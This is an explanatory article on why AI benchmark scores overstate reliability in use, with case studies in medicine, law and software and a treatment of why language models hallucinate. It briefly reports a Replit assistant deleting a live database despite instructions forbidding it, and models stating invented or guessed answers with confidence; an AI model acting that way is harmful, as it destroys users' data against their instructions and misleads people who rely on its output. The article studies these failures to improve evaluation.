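# The gap between AI benchmark scores and reliability in use, and why it matters for safety

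## What a test score measures and what reliability requires

AI systems that do well on standard tests can still give wrong or invented answers when people rely on them for real work. Some researchers call this the capability-reliability gap. Others, who focus on the weakness of the tests, call it an evaluation gap. The study of this gap draws on computer science, statistics and reliability engineering. It matters to anyone who has to decide whether a chatbot, diagnostic tool or automated assistant is good enough to use.

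The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, says that leading language models, the programs behind chatbots, score over 90% on MMLU, a set of undergraduate-level multiple-choice questions in subjects from chemistry to law. But in May 2026 a Louisiana judge fined a lawyer US$1,000 over a brief the lawyer had written with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Seven quotations from earlier court rulings either did not appear in those rulings or misrepresented them. A law clerk had caught other invented quotations in a first draft, and the lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

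The score and the fine are compatible. An exam of this kind rewards picking the right option from a short list, and a model that does so has shown it can retrieve a good deal of law. The brief needed real quotations, reproduced word for word, or at least a mark beside the doubtful ones, and the exam tests for neither. The lawyer bears much of the blame, and a single case doesn't show how common such errors are.

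### Basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and researchers use to compare AI systems. It measures capability, or what a system can do under test conditions, which evaluators usually report as an average success rate. Reliability is how dependably a system does its task in deployment, when real people use it for real purposes. A reliable system does the task the same way each time, keeps doing it under small changes, gives warning when it is likely to fail, and does limited damage when it does fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines reliability more narrowly in its glossary, as consistently performing the intended function under the conditions the system was designed for. That definition does not require the system to warn of likely failures or limit the damage they do.

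A narrow tool is a system built or used for one bounded task, such as flagging sepsis in hospital patients or finding case law. It may run on any model, including the same general-purpose model that runs a public chatbot. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as issuing a refund or editing a file, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text. An agent's error may take effect without anyone reading the output first.

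The terms for error are less settled, so two papers on hallucination may be counting different things. In common use, a hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement from a language model. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue for a stricter definition that counts only wrong answers given without any expression of doubt. They reviewed papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025 and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought that researchers should keep hallucination separate from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work.

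Using a separate term, "confident error", for the stricter idea avoids some of this trouble. A confident error is a wrong output without a signal of doubt that matches its real chance of being wrong. The output need not be a sentence. A sepsis alarm that stays silent when a patient has sepsis makes a confident error, though few people would call it a hallucination. The opposite behaviour is abstention, or declining to answer, such as by saying "I don't know". A hedged answer falls between a flat answer and an abstention, and its usefulness depends on whether the doubt it expresses matches its real chance of being wrong.

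Calibration is one test of that. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its actual success, so that claims made at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Good calibration still may not help a user decide which answers to check. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a system that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. This system is perfectly calibrated but lacks discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones by the confidence it assigns them.

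### How a benchmark yields its number

The arithmetic is simple. Evaluators take a list of *n* tasks with known answers and run the system on each, often only once. A scoring rule gives each output a mark *y* of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the reported accuracy is the mean:

accuracy = (*y*₁ + *y*₂ + … + *y*ₙ) / *n*

Practice around this formula is still developing. In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited comments on draft guidance for benchmark tests. Its notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

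The same test score can be used to estimate two different things. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of its statistical work on AI testing, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because the test questions are only a sample of that population. One model can therefore beat another by a statistically significant margin on the benchmark without a significant difference in generalized accuracy. Buyers mostly want to know generalized accuracy, but it is still an average over questions like those in the test, so it leaves out much about a model's failures.

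An overall test score does not show which tasks a model fails. When NIST analysed the results of 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it found that the chemistry questions were particularly difficult for them. The difficulty labels assigned by the question writers were also only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. People tend to assume that a system that handles hard questions will handle easy ones, so they may misjudge where it will fail.

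An average score also doesn't show whether a model fails the same tasks each time. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. One part consists of word problems about small tables of data, and the other of logical arguments that the model must judge valid or invalid. On the table problems, the models' results varied less between attempts at the same question, but more from question to question, than on the logical arguments.

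The average also doesn't record how bad a failure is. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical file-management agents with the same accuracy. One occasionally misnames a folder, while the other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. Each failure lowers the score by the same amount. A similar failure occurred in 2025, when an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions that forbade it.

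Finally, a test score omits any warning the model gave that its answer might be wrong. If grading recognises only right and wrong, a confident error, a hedged error and an "I don't know" all earn zero, which is one reason models guess. The difference matters to users, because someone who reads "I am not sure this case exists" will probably look it up.

### Two systems, both right nine times in ten

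Suppose a travel company has two systems for answering questions about its booking rules, and tests both on the same 1,000 questions. Each gets about 900 right. One always fails on the same 100 questions, all about group bookings, and the company knows this. The other has a one-in-ten chance of failing on each question.

A single run of the test cannot tell the two systems apart, because each fails about a hundred questions. A second run can, because the system with the fixed weakness will fail the same hundred questions again, while the erratic system will fail about a hundred questions of which only around ten were among its earlier failures.

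If the system has the fixed weakness, the company can send every group booking to a member of staff and let the system handle the rest, where it makes no mistakes. The erratic system can fail on any kind of question, so somebody has to check all thousand answers to find the hundred bad ones, which takes up most of the labour saved. Researchers at Princeton University make the same contrast central to *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a submission to the institute, and argue that testers should routinely run every task several times.

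But the advantage of the fixed weakness depends heavily on someone knowing about it. If nobody has noticed the pattern, every customer with a group booking gets a wrong answer, and asking again produces the same one. Random errors show up when a question is repeated. If the erratic system answers each question three times and its errors are independent, at least two of the three answers will be right about 97% of the time, so a simple majority vote removes most of the problem. Voting doesn't help with the fixed weakness, or after an agent has acted on a single bad attempt. Real systems have both kinds of error, which is a reason to measure the mix instead of assuming it.

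Consistency would stop being a separate concern if systems became perfectly accurate, since a system that is always right is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but reply that current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. In *New Paper*, a plain-language essay on the same research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan offer the judgement that, for high-stakes unsupervised work, the pattern of remaining failures would stop mattering only above a threshold somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy. Below that, the importance of consistency depends largely on who reads the output. A programmer who reviews each suggestion can tolerate an erratic assistant, and some variation is useful for brainstorming.

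### Reliability in aviation and nuclear power

Engineers have long defined reliability more strictly, as the probability that a system will do its job for a stated length of time, under stated conditions, without failing. Aviation regulators classify failures by severity, from minor to catastrophic, and require the worst to be the rarest, with a target of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. In nuclear power, protection systems must respond within set times whenever a shutdown is needed, and analysts model thousands of ways a plant could fail, estimating the probability and consequence of each. An average success rate would be of little use to either industry. Rabanser and colleagues take four recurring requirements from such fields (consistent behaviour, robustness to changed conditions, predictable failure and bounded harm) and turn them into twelve metrics for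 AI agents.

As they acknowledge, the classical definition of reliability does not transfer cleanly, because it assumes that everyone agrees on what a failure is, what demands the system will meet and under what conditions it will run. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, or meet web pages and instructions that no designer listed in advance. The new metrics therefore describe observed behaviour and do not give the kind of guarantee that an aircraft certificate implies. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) approach the problem as reliability engineers and keep more of the classical method. They argue that a claim of reliability means nothing without a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and documented evidence, and that the evidence may no longer hold when someone changes the model, the prompt or a connected tool.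 They also count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and abstains or hands the case to a person, a response that the usual benchmark would mark wrong.

### Ignorance, overconfidence and deception

Discussions of AI error often fail to distinguish between not knowing, not knowing that one does not know, and knowing but saying otherwise. Saying that a language model "knows" something is shorthand, meaning roughly that the information is stored in the model in a form that some prompt can bring out.

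Ignorance is the simplest case. A model whose training data ended before a court ruling has no record of that ruling. This need not hurt anyone, because the system can abstain or look the ruling up. An overconfident system describes the ruling anyway, in the same tone it uses for everything else. Yona and colleagues call this an "honest mistake" when the model has no internal sign of doubt either. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some goal, so a false statement alone does not qualify, even if it is fluent and damaging.

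Two kinds of error can look like deception without being deception. Kim and colleagues reworded questions that models had answered wrongly, without adding hints, to see whether any version brought out the right answer. They call the error a semantic illusion if some version did, and a confabulation if none did and the model never expressed doubt. The term "semantic illusion" comes from a well-known quirk of human memory. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. So if a model gets a fact wrong and then gets it right after a rewording, that doesn't show that it lied the first time. The test can also mistake a semantic illusion for a confabulation, because a wording that nobody tried might have brought out the right answer.

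The other kind concerns uncertainty that a model does not express. A model may give conflicting answers when asked the same question several times, which is a sign of internal uncertainty, yet state each answer as settled fact. Yona and colleagues want the wording to match the uncertainty, so that "I am confident" would mean that the model is likely to give the same answer again. They think this is more attainable than eliminating error, because the model does not have to recognise which of its beliefs are true. A mismatch between wording and internal state is closer to deception than plain ignorance is, but it still does not involve a goal of deceiving.

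Ignorance, overconfidence and deception need different remedies. Access to a good database helps with ignorance. It helps with overconfidence only if something prompts the system to consult it, and a deceptive system could consult it and misreport what it found. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also treats these problems as different risks, with reliability failures in one section and loss of control, for which deception is a relevant capability, in another. On the reported facts, the Louisiana brief looks like overconfidence, with no sign of a purpose behind the invented quotations, though the judge would have had the same work looking them up whatever the cause.

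The first question is how large the gap is between the performance people would expect from the scores and the performance they get in use. The second is whether ordinary errors like these, which involve no hostile intent or escape from human control, affect safety or only product quality.

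## Why a system does worse in use than on its test

A test score predicts performance in use only if the test resembles the job. The inputs may differ from those in the test, ordinary users may get less out of the system than the testers did, the job may require more than the scoring rule checks, or the test may contain errors. Variation between runs and scoring that rewards guessing add to the problem. In several studies that compared test and use for the same system or task, the size of the gap, and sometimes its direction, depended on which of these causes were present.

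### The inputs change

In 2018, Epic Systems, whose software runs the patient records of many US hospitals, released a model that predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection and a leading cause of death among hospital patients. The model gives each patient a risk score and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Developers usually report how well such a model separates patients with sepsis from those without it as the area under the curve, or AUC. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random scores would give an AUC of about 50%.

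Epic reported an AUC of 76% to 83% for its sepsis prediction model. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 63%. According to a summary by Patient Safety Solutions, the model missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all patients.

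Much of the difference between Epic's results and the University of Michigan's came from how each defined sepsis, rather than from unfamiliar patients. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated each case's onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use, and gave the model no credit for alerts that came after a clinician had already acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

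Comparing hospitals under a single definition gives better evidence that the inputs matter. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) applied the same criteria at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, and the AUC of Epic's original model ranged from 65% to 84%. Earlier outside checks had found AUCs from 47% to 83%, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The patients at one hospital can also change. In April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses said there were too many. According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, the new mix of patients may have made the model less accurate, or the alerts may have been accurate but more than a stretched staff could handle.

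Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. In the company's own tests, this version had an AUC of 83% to 86%. In the 2026 study, which covered 227,091 hospital visits, it scored between 82% and 92% and beat the original at every site. So it did about as well in use as on its test, or better. But the study left out some hard cases, because it excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available. At some sites, these patients made up as many as 30% of all sepsis cases.

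Most of the new model's alerts were still false, because sepsis is rare among the patients it scores. At Michigan, about 41 of every 1,000 patients in the analysis had sepsis. With the threshold set to catch 60% of them, the model flagged about 25 of the 41. It also flagged 17% of the other 959 patients, or about 163 people, so only 13% of the flagged patients had sepsis. That share was no higher than 26% at any of the four health systems. The threshold that caught 60% of cases varied from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss far more cases than it expected. Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to check the model on their own patients. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the original version.

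Google's screening tool for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, could identify the disease from eye scans with more than 90% accuracy, but its inputs changed when clinics used it. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed nurses using the tool in 11 clinics in Thailand for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. The nurses scanned dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the tool rejected more than a fifth of the images, as MIT Technology Review reported in *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Slow internet connections caused further delays. One nurse described a morning when the clinic could screen only ten patients in the first two hours.

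When the system rejected an image, it abstained from giving a result, but the patient still had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some nurses believed that the eyes in question were healthy. The research team's first remedy was to have eye specialists review the unreadable images alongside the patient's medical records, so that only patients who needed a referral had to travel, according to Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*.

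Later studies found that the tool remained accurate in use. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme. The tool was right about sight-threatening disease 94.7% of the time, compared with 93.5% for specialists who read the same images, and it missed fewer cases. By 2025, it had screened about 600,000 patients in India. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined a random sample of 4,537 and found that the tool caught 97.0% of severe cases and correctly cleared 96.4% of the rest, much as in earlier studies. It graded the severe cases it missed as moderate, so those patients still got a referral.

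These figures cover only the photographs that the tool accepted. It classified 20.9% of the Indian images as unreadable, compared with 13.1% for the ophthalmologists who checked them, and the problem was worst among patients over 60. The sample also included only images on which three graders could agree, which probably made it somewhat easier than the full caseload. Several of the researchers worked for Google. Still, the deployment was large, and the tool was as accurate on the images it graded as it had been in its tests.

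### The user changes the result

A chatbot's answer depends on what the user tells it, but a benchmark normally supplies all the relevant facts at once. A study by Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, measured how much this matters for medical advice. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, the researchers wrote scenarios describing ten medical conditions and first gave them directly to the language models GPT-4o, Command R+ and Llama 3. The models identified the condition 95% of the time and recommended the right action, such as calling a doctor or going to urgent care, about 56% of the time.

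The researchers then gave the scenarios to almost 1,300 volunteers, randomly assigning them either to consult one of the three models or to join a control group that used another method, for most people a search engine. The chatbot users identified the condition less than 35% of the time, compared with more than 40% for the control group, a statistically significant difference. They chose the right action in about 44% of cases. The chatbot users scored about 60 points lower than the models alone on naming the condition, but only about 12 points lower on choosing the action, which the models had done much less well.

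Adam Mahdi, whose laboratory ran the study, attributes most of the loss to the interaction between people and the models. People tended to give information a little at a time, and partial or irrelevant details easily misled the models. Some participants ignored a correct diagnosis. The models' sensitivity to wording also contributed. Two volunteers described symptoms of the same kind of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o, and both mentioned a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One said the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and the model told that person to get help immediately. The other called it a "terrible headache", and the model suggested a migraine and rest in a dark room, which could have been fatal. A doctor would normally have asked how the headache started.

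The volunteers were acting out scenarios and were not ill themselves, and the models date from 2024. Newer models may be better at asking for missing facts, but a higher score on the same kind of medical test would not show whether they are, because the 2024 models already identified 95% of the conditions when working alone.

### The scoring rule is narrower than the job

Most software benchmarks score code with automated tests, but in practice people decide whether to use it. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, has 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. For each problem, a system receives a report of a fault and must change the code to fix it. It passes if the changed code passes a set of tests that the system cannot see. In a real project, a maintainer (one of the people responsible for the code) would also review the change before merging it into the main version.

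METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares these two standards. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, which shows how much reviewers' judgements vary. METR allowed for this by dividing every acceptance rate by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% would become 50%.

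After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points lower than the automated test score, compared with about 35 points without it. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. METR found much the same when it counted any change that they rated as more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, so the gap did not depend on the maintainers being strict about the final details.

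How dangerous the gap is depends partly on why the changes were rejected. Some fixed the fault but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which mostly makes extra work for a maintainer. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or didn't solve the reported problem, even though they had passed the tests. Someone who trusted the tests would have installed those faults without warning.

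METR does not take the result as proof that the models couldn't produce acceptable work. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises a change after review, and better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The maintainers also worked without some of their usual automated checks. But METR told them not to reject changes for lacking new tests, which made the review easier to pass than a real one. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The gap may help explain why METR had found in early 2025 that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, even though the leading models at the time could already solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified.

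### The test is flawed or leaked

SWE-bench Verified is also subject to contamination. Its problems and solutions are public, so models may have been trained on them, which means that a score partly measures memory. OpenAI, which created the Verified version in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company had used GPT-5 to question three other models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and draw out what they had memorized about each problem. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some of the tasks. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 Flash did this when given only the task's identification number.

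Contamination raises scores, but faulty tests can lower them. OpenAI had experienced engineers examine 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found that 59.4% of these, or about 82 tasks, had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for a very capable model or person. One task's tests required a function name that the instructions never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. If all the flawed tasks were impossible, a perfect programmer who had never seen the answers would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so many of the remaining failures probably came from flaws in the benchmark.

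This seems to conflict with METR's study, which assumed that the tests rarely reject good work. METR checked that assumption by showing maintainers 31 changes, across 27 problems, that had failed the tests, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a change on only one problem. The conflict is smaller than it seems, because OpenAI's engineers asked whether a test could reject a correct fix, and they looked only at problems that a strong model kept failing. METR's maintainers judged particular changes, which may have had other faults, and their sample of 27 problems was small.

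OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It later audited that benchmark too, and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Of the 731 public tasks, a review by AI agents under human supervision judged 200 to be broken, and a separate review by software engineers found 249. By the lower count, 531 tasks were sound. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. Some broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass, and in others the model may have guessed or remembered a requirement that the instructions left out. The score was probably too generous on some tasks and too harsh on others, and it's unclear from the total which effect was larger.

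Wrong answer keys distort measures of confidence even more than measures of accuracy. *τ-bench*, a benchmark in which agents handle customer service requests, has some wrong official answers. An agent that solves one of these tasks correctly and with high confidence is marked wrong and also appears overconfident. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, by Princeton researchers, reports that when the tasks with known errors were removed, almost every agent's confidence predicted its success better than it had on the full set.

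### Work samples

Giving a system whole pieces of real work and having people judge the results can make a test more like the job. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 completed projects, most of them from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost US$200. An AI agent received the same brief and files as the professional, and trained evaluators compared their work. The agent succeeded only if a reasonable client would have accepted its work as at least as good as the professional's.

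This design deals with some of the problems above. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private to guard against contamination. Human evaluators judged each product as a whole instead of using a detailed marking scheme, because design work could meet the listed requirements and still fall short of professional standards. The evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time.

The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025, although other work had found AI models to be close to human performance on tasks common to many professions, such as writing, web search and administration. Mazeika and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks concentrated on software, research and writing, where the models were already relatively strong, while most freelance work is in other fields. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported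 higher success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Even the best of these systems falls short on most of the projects. Someone who knew only AI's results in mathematics would probably expect the same systems to manage a US$200 design job, because in 2026 AI solved problems that people had failed to solve for decades. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months.

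Part of the explanation may be that a computer can check a formal proof, so if thousands of agents fail and one succeeds, a program can find the successful proof. No comparable check exists for an architectural drawing or an edited video, and Mazeika and colleagues relied on human evaluators because automated ones were not good enough. A client who receives a single finished product also doesn't benefit from the possibility that another attempt might have been better. This suggests that a system's success in one field is weak evidence of its success in another, particularly when only one of them has a quick and reliable check.

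Work samples are only a partial remedy. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that involve dealing with other people, so it would not detect the kind of loss that Bean and colleagues found. It also leaves out physical work and anything the evaluators could not easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end software, so a score of 41.3% does not mean that AI can do 41.3% of freelance work. The score is also an average, so it doesn't show how bad each failure is.

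### Whether the gap is closing

The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months shows that performance on realistic work can improve very quickly, so 2025 measurements of the gap are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. The rise does not show whether performance in use is catching up with test scores. METR found that the maintainers' acceptance rate was rising about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the automated score, which would mean a widening gap, but the evidence was weak. When METR looked only at models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to about 4 points, well within the margin of error. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' reliability had improved much less than their accuracy over two years of model releases.

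The gap may narrow as systems improve, because a benchmark score cannot go above 100%. Once the leading systems score close to that, further improvement will show up mostly in use. But people also give better systems harder work, which the old test no longer represents. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its own index of AI capabilities.

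## Why language models state wrong answers with confidence

Part of the gap between test scores and performance in use comes from models that guess when they have too little information and state the guess in the same tone as a fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by three researchers at OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed an explanation that much later research tests or builds on. A revised version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

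"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, leads to some false statements even if everything in that text is true. Later training could remove these errors, but the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing, so models keep guessing. The paper supports its argument about pretraining with a mathematical proof. Its argument about tests combines simple arithmetic with a claim about how developers respond to scores, for which the evidence is weaker.

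### From checking statements to generating them

A pretrained model assigns a probability to every possible text and generates text according to those probabilities. Kalai and colleagues divide the plausible texts into valid ones and errors, and define the model's error rate as the total probability it gives to the errors.

They then use the same model as a checker. Suppose someone mixes valid statements, drawn from the same source as the training text, with an equal number of randomly chosen errors. The checker accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above a cut-off, which is 1 divided by the number of possible errors. The misclassification rate is the share of the mixture that the checker labels wrongly. For any language model,

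error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − *V*/*E* − *δ*

where *V* is the number of valid texts, *E* is the number of errors and *δ* is a measure of poor calibration.

When the checker accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above the cut-off and so will sometimes generate it. Each such error makes up 1/(2*E*) of the mixture but more than 1/*E* of the model's output, which explains the factor of 2.

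The checker can also wrongly reject a true statement because the model gives it a probability below the cut-off. Suppose such statements make up 30% of real text. About 30% of a well-calibrated model's output will then also fall below the cut-off. Valid texts with such low probabilities are too few to make up that share, so most of it must be errors.

The term *V*/*E* is small when a question has many more wrong answers than valid ones. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so *V*/*E* is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. The term *δ* is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the cut-off and the share of real text that does. Pretraining tends to make *δ* small because, if the model put too much or too little probability above the cut-off, rescaling its probabilities would help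 it predict the training text better, which is the goal of pretraining.

### Birthdays and capital cities

Models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text. Birthdays follow no such pattern and can't be predicted from people's names. For facts like this, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate depends on the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

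A model can get a birthday wrong because its training text never included it, not because the model forgets facts it has seen once. Alan Turing worked out that the share of items that appear only once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, about a fifth of further birthdays will belong to people whose birthdays are not in that text, and for them the model can only guess among 365 dates.

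The full theorem subtracts a little more from the singleton rate. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

where *N* is the number of training examples and *E* is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question. The third term allows for chance. With a million examples it is about 12 percentage points, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of only about 8% in a perfectly calibrated model. With 100 million examples the guarantee rises to about 18%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to roughly the singleton rate, so nobody can raise this minimum by much.

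Capital cities appear many times in the training text, so their singleton rate (the share of facts that appear exactly once) is close to zero. The theorem therefore sets no minimum for errors about them, and models rarely get them wrong.

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) supports the link with an experiment on much simpler models, which predict each item from the one before it. Miao and Kearns trained these models on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements the models produced rose from about 0% to 50%. It stayed below the share of facts seen once because calibration also got worse. They also fine-tuned language models on biographies, and found that repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which makes a model overconfident about those facts, cut hallucination by up to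 40%. Both experiments were small and controlled, and Kalai and Vempala themselves reviewed the paper for the journal.

The theorem does not make hallucination inevitable. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, and neither would one that only recited true documents from its training text. Both would imitate their training text poorly, so *δ* would be large and the minimum would disappear. Vempala (2025), in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, says that later training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

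A trustworthy model should therefore be poorly calibrated in the theorem's sense, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to texts with how often those texts occur in the training distribution. Users care about a different kind of calibration, which is whether the confidence a model expresses matches its chance of being right. A model that says "I don't know" at the right moments can be well calibrated in this second sense while departing from its training text.

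### How grading rewards a guess

Suppose a model has probability *p* of answering a question correctly. Under right-or-wrong scoring, answering earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none. A guess therefore never scores worse than an abstention, and it scores better on average if it has any chance of being right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example of guessing someone's birthday, which has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point.

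A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer loses *L* points, answering earns *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average. This is more than zero, the score for abstaining, only if

*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*)

The right-hand side is the guessing threshold, *t*. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. A model with a 60% chance of being right should answer if the penalty is 1, because it gains 0.2 points on average. It should abstain if the penalty is 3, because answering would lose 0.6 points on average. Evaluators can create the same incentive without a penalty by awarding *t* points for abstaining.

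Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even on WildBench, "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 points out of 10, while an answer with factual errors could earn 5 or 6.

A model's accuracy score can hide how often it gives wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was right on 20.6% and its GPT-5-mini on 16.0%. But o4-mini was wrong on 76.8% of the questions and GPT-5-mini on only 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini abstained on most of the questions it didn't get right. When researchers told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini became slightly more accurate, at 21.8% to 20.2%, so o4-mini's original lead came from its greater willingness to guess. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) raises this as a general problem for evaluators, since a change in a score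 may reflect a new threshold for answering rather than a new ability.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose that test questions state how the evaluator will score errors and abstentions, which they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, as students do in exams.

The test of this idea used the SimpleQA questions and four leading models of the time. Each model answered every question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The table gives the average score per question, first without this check and then with it.

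| Model | No penalty, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

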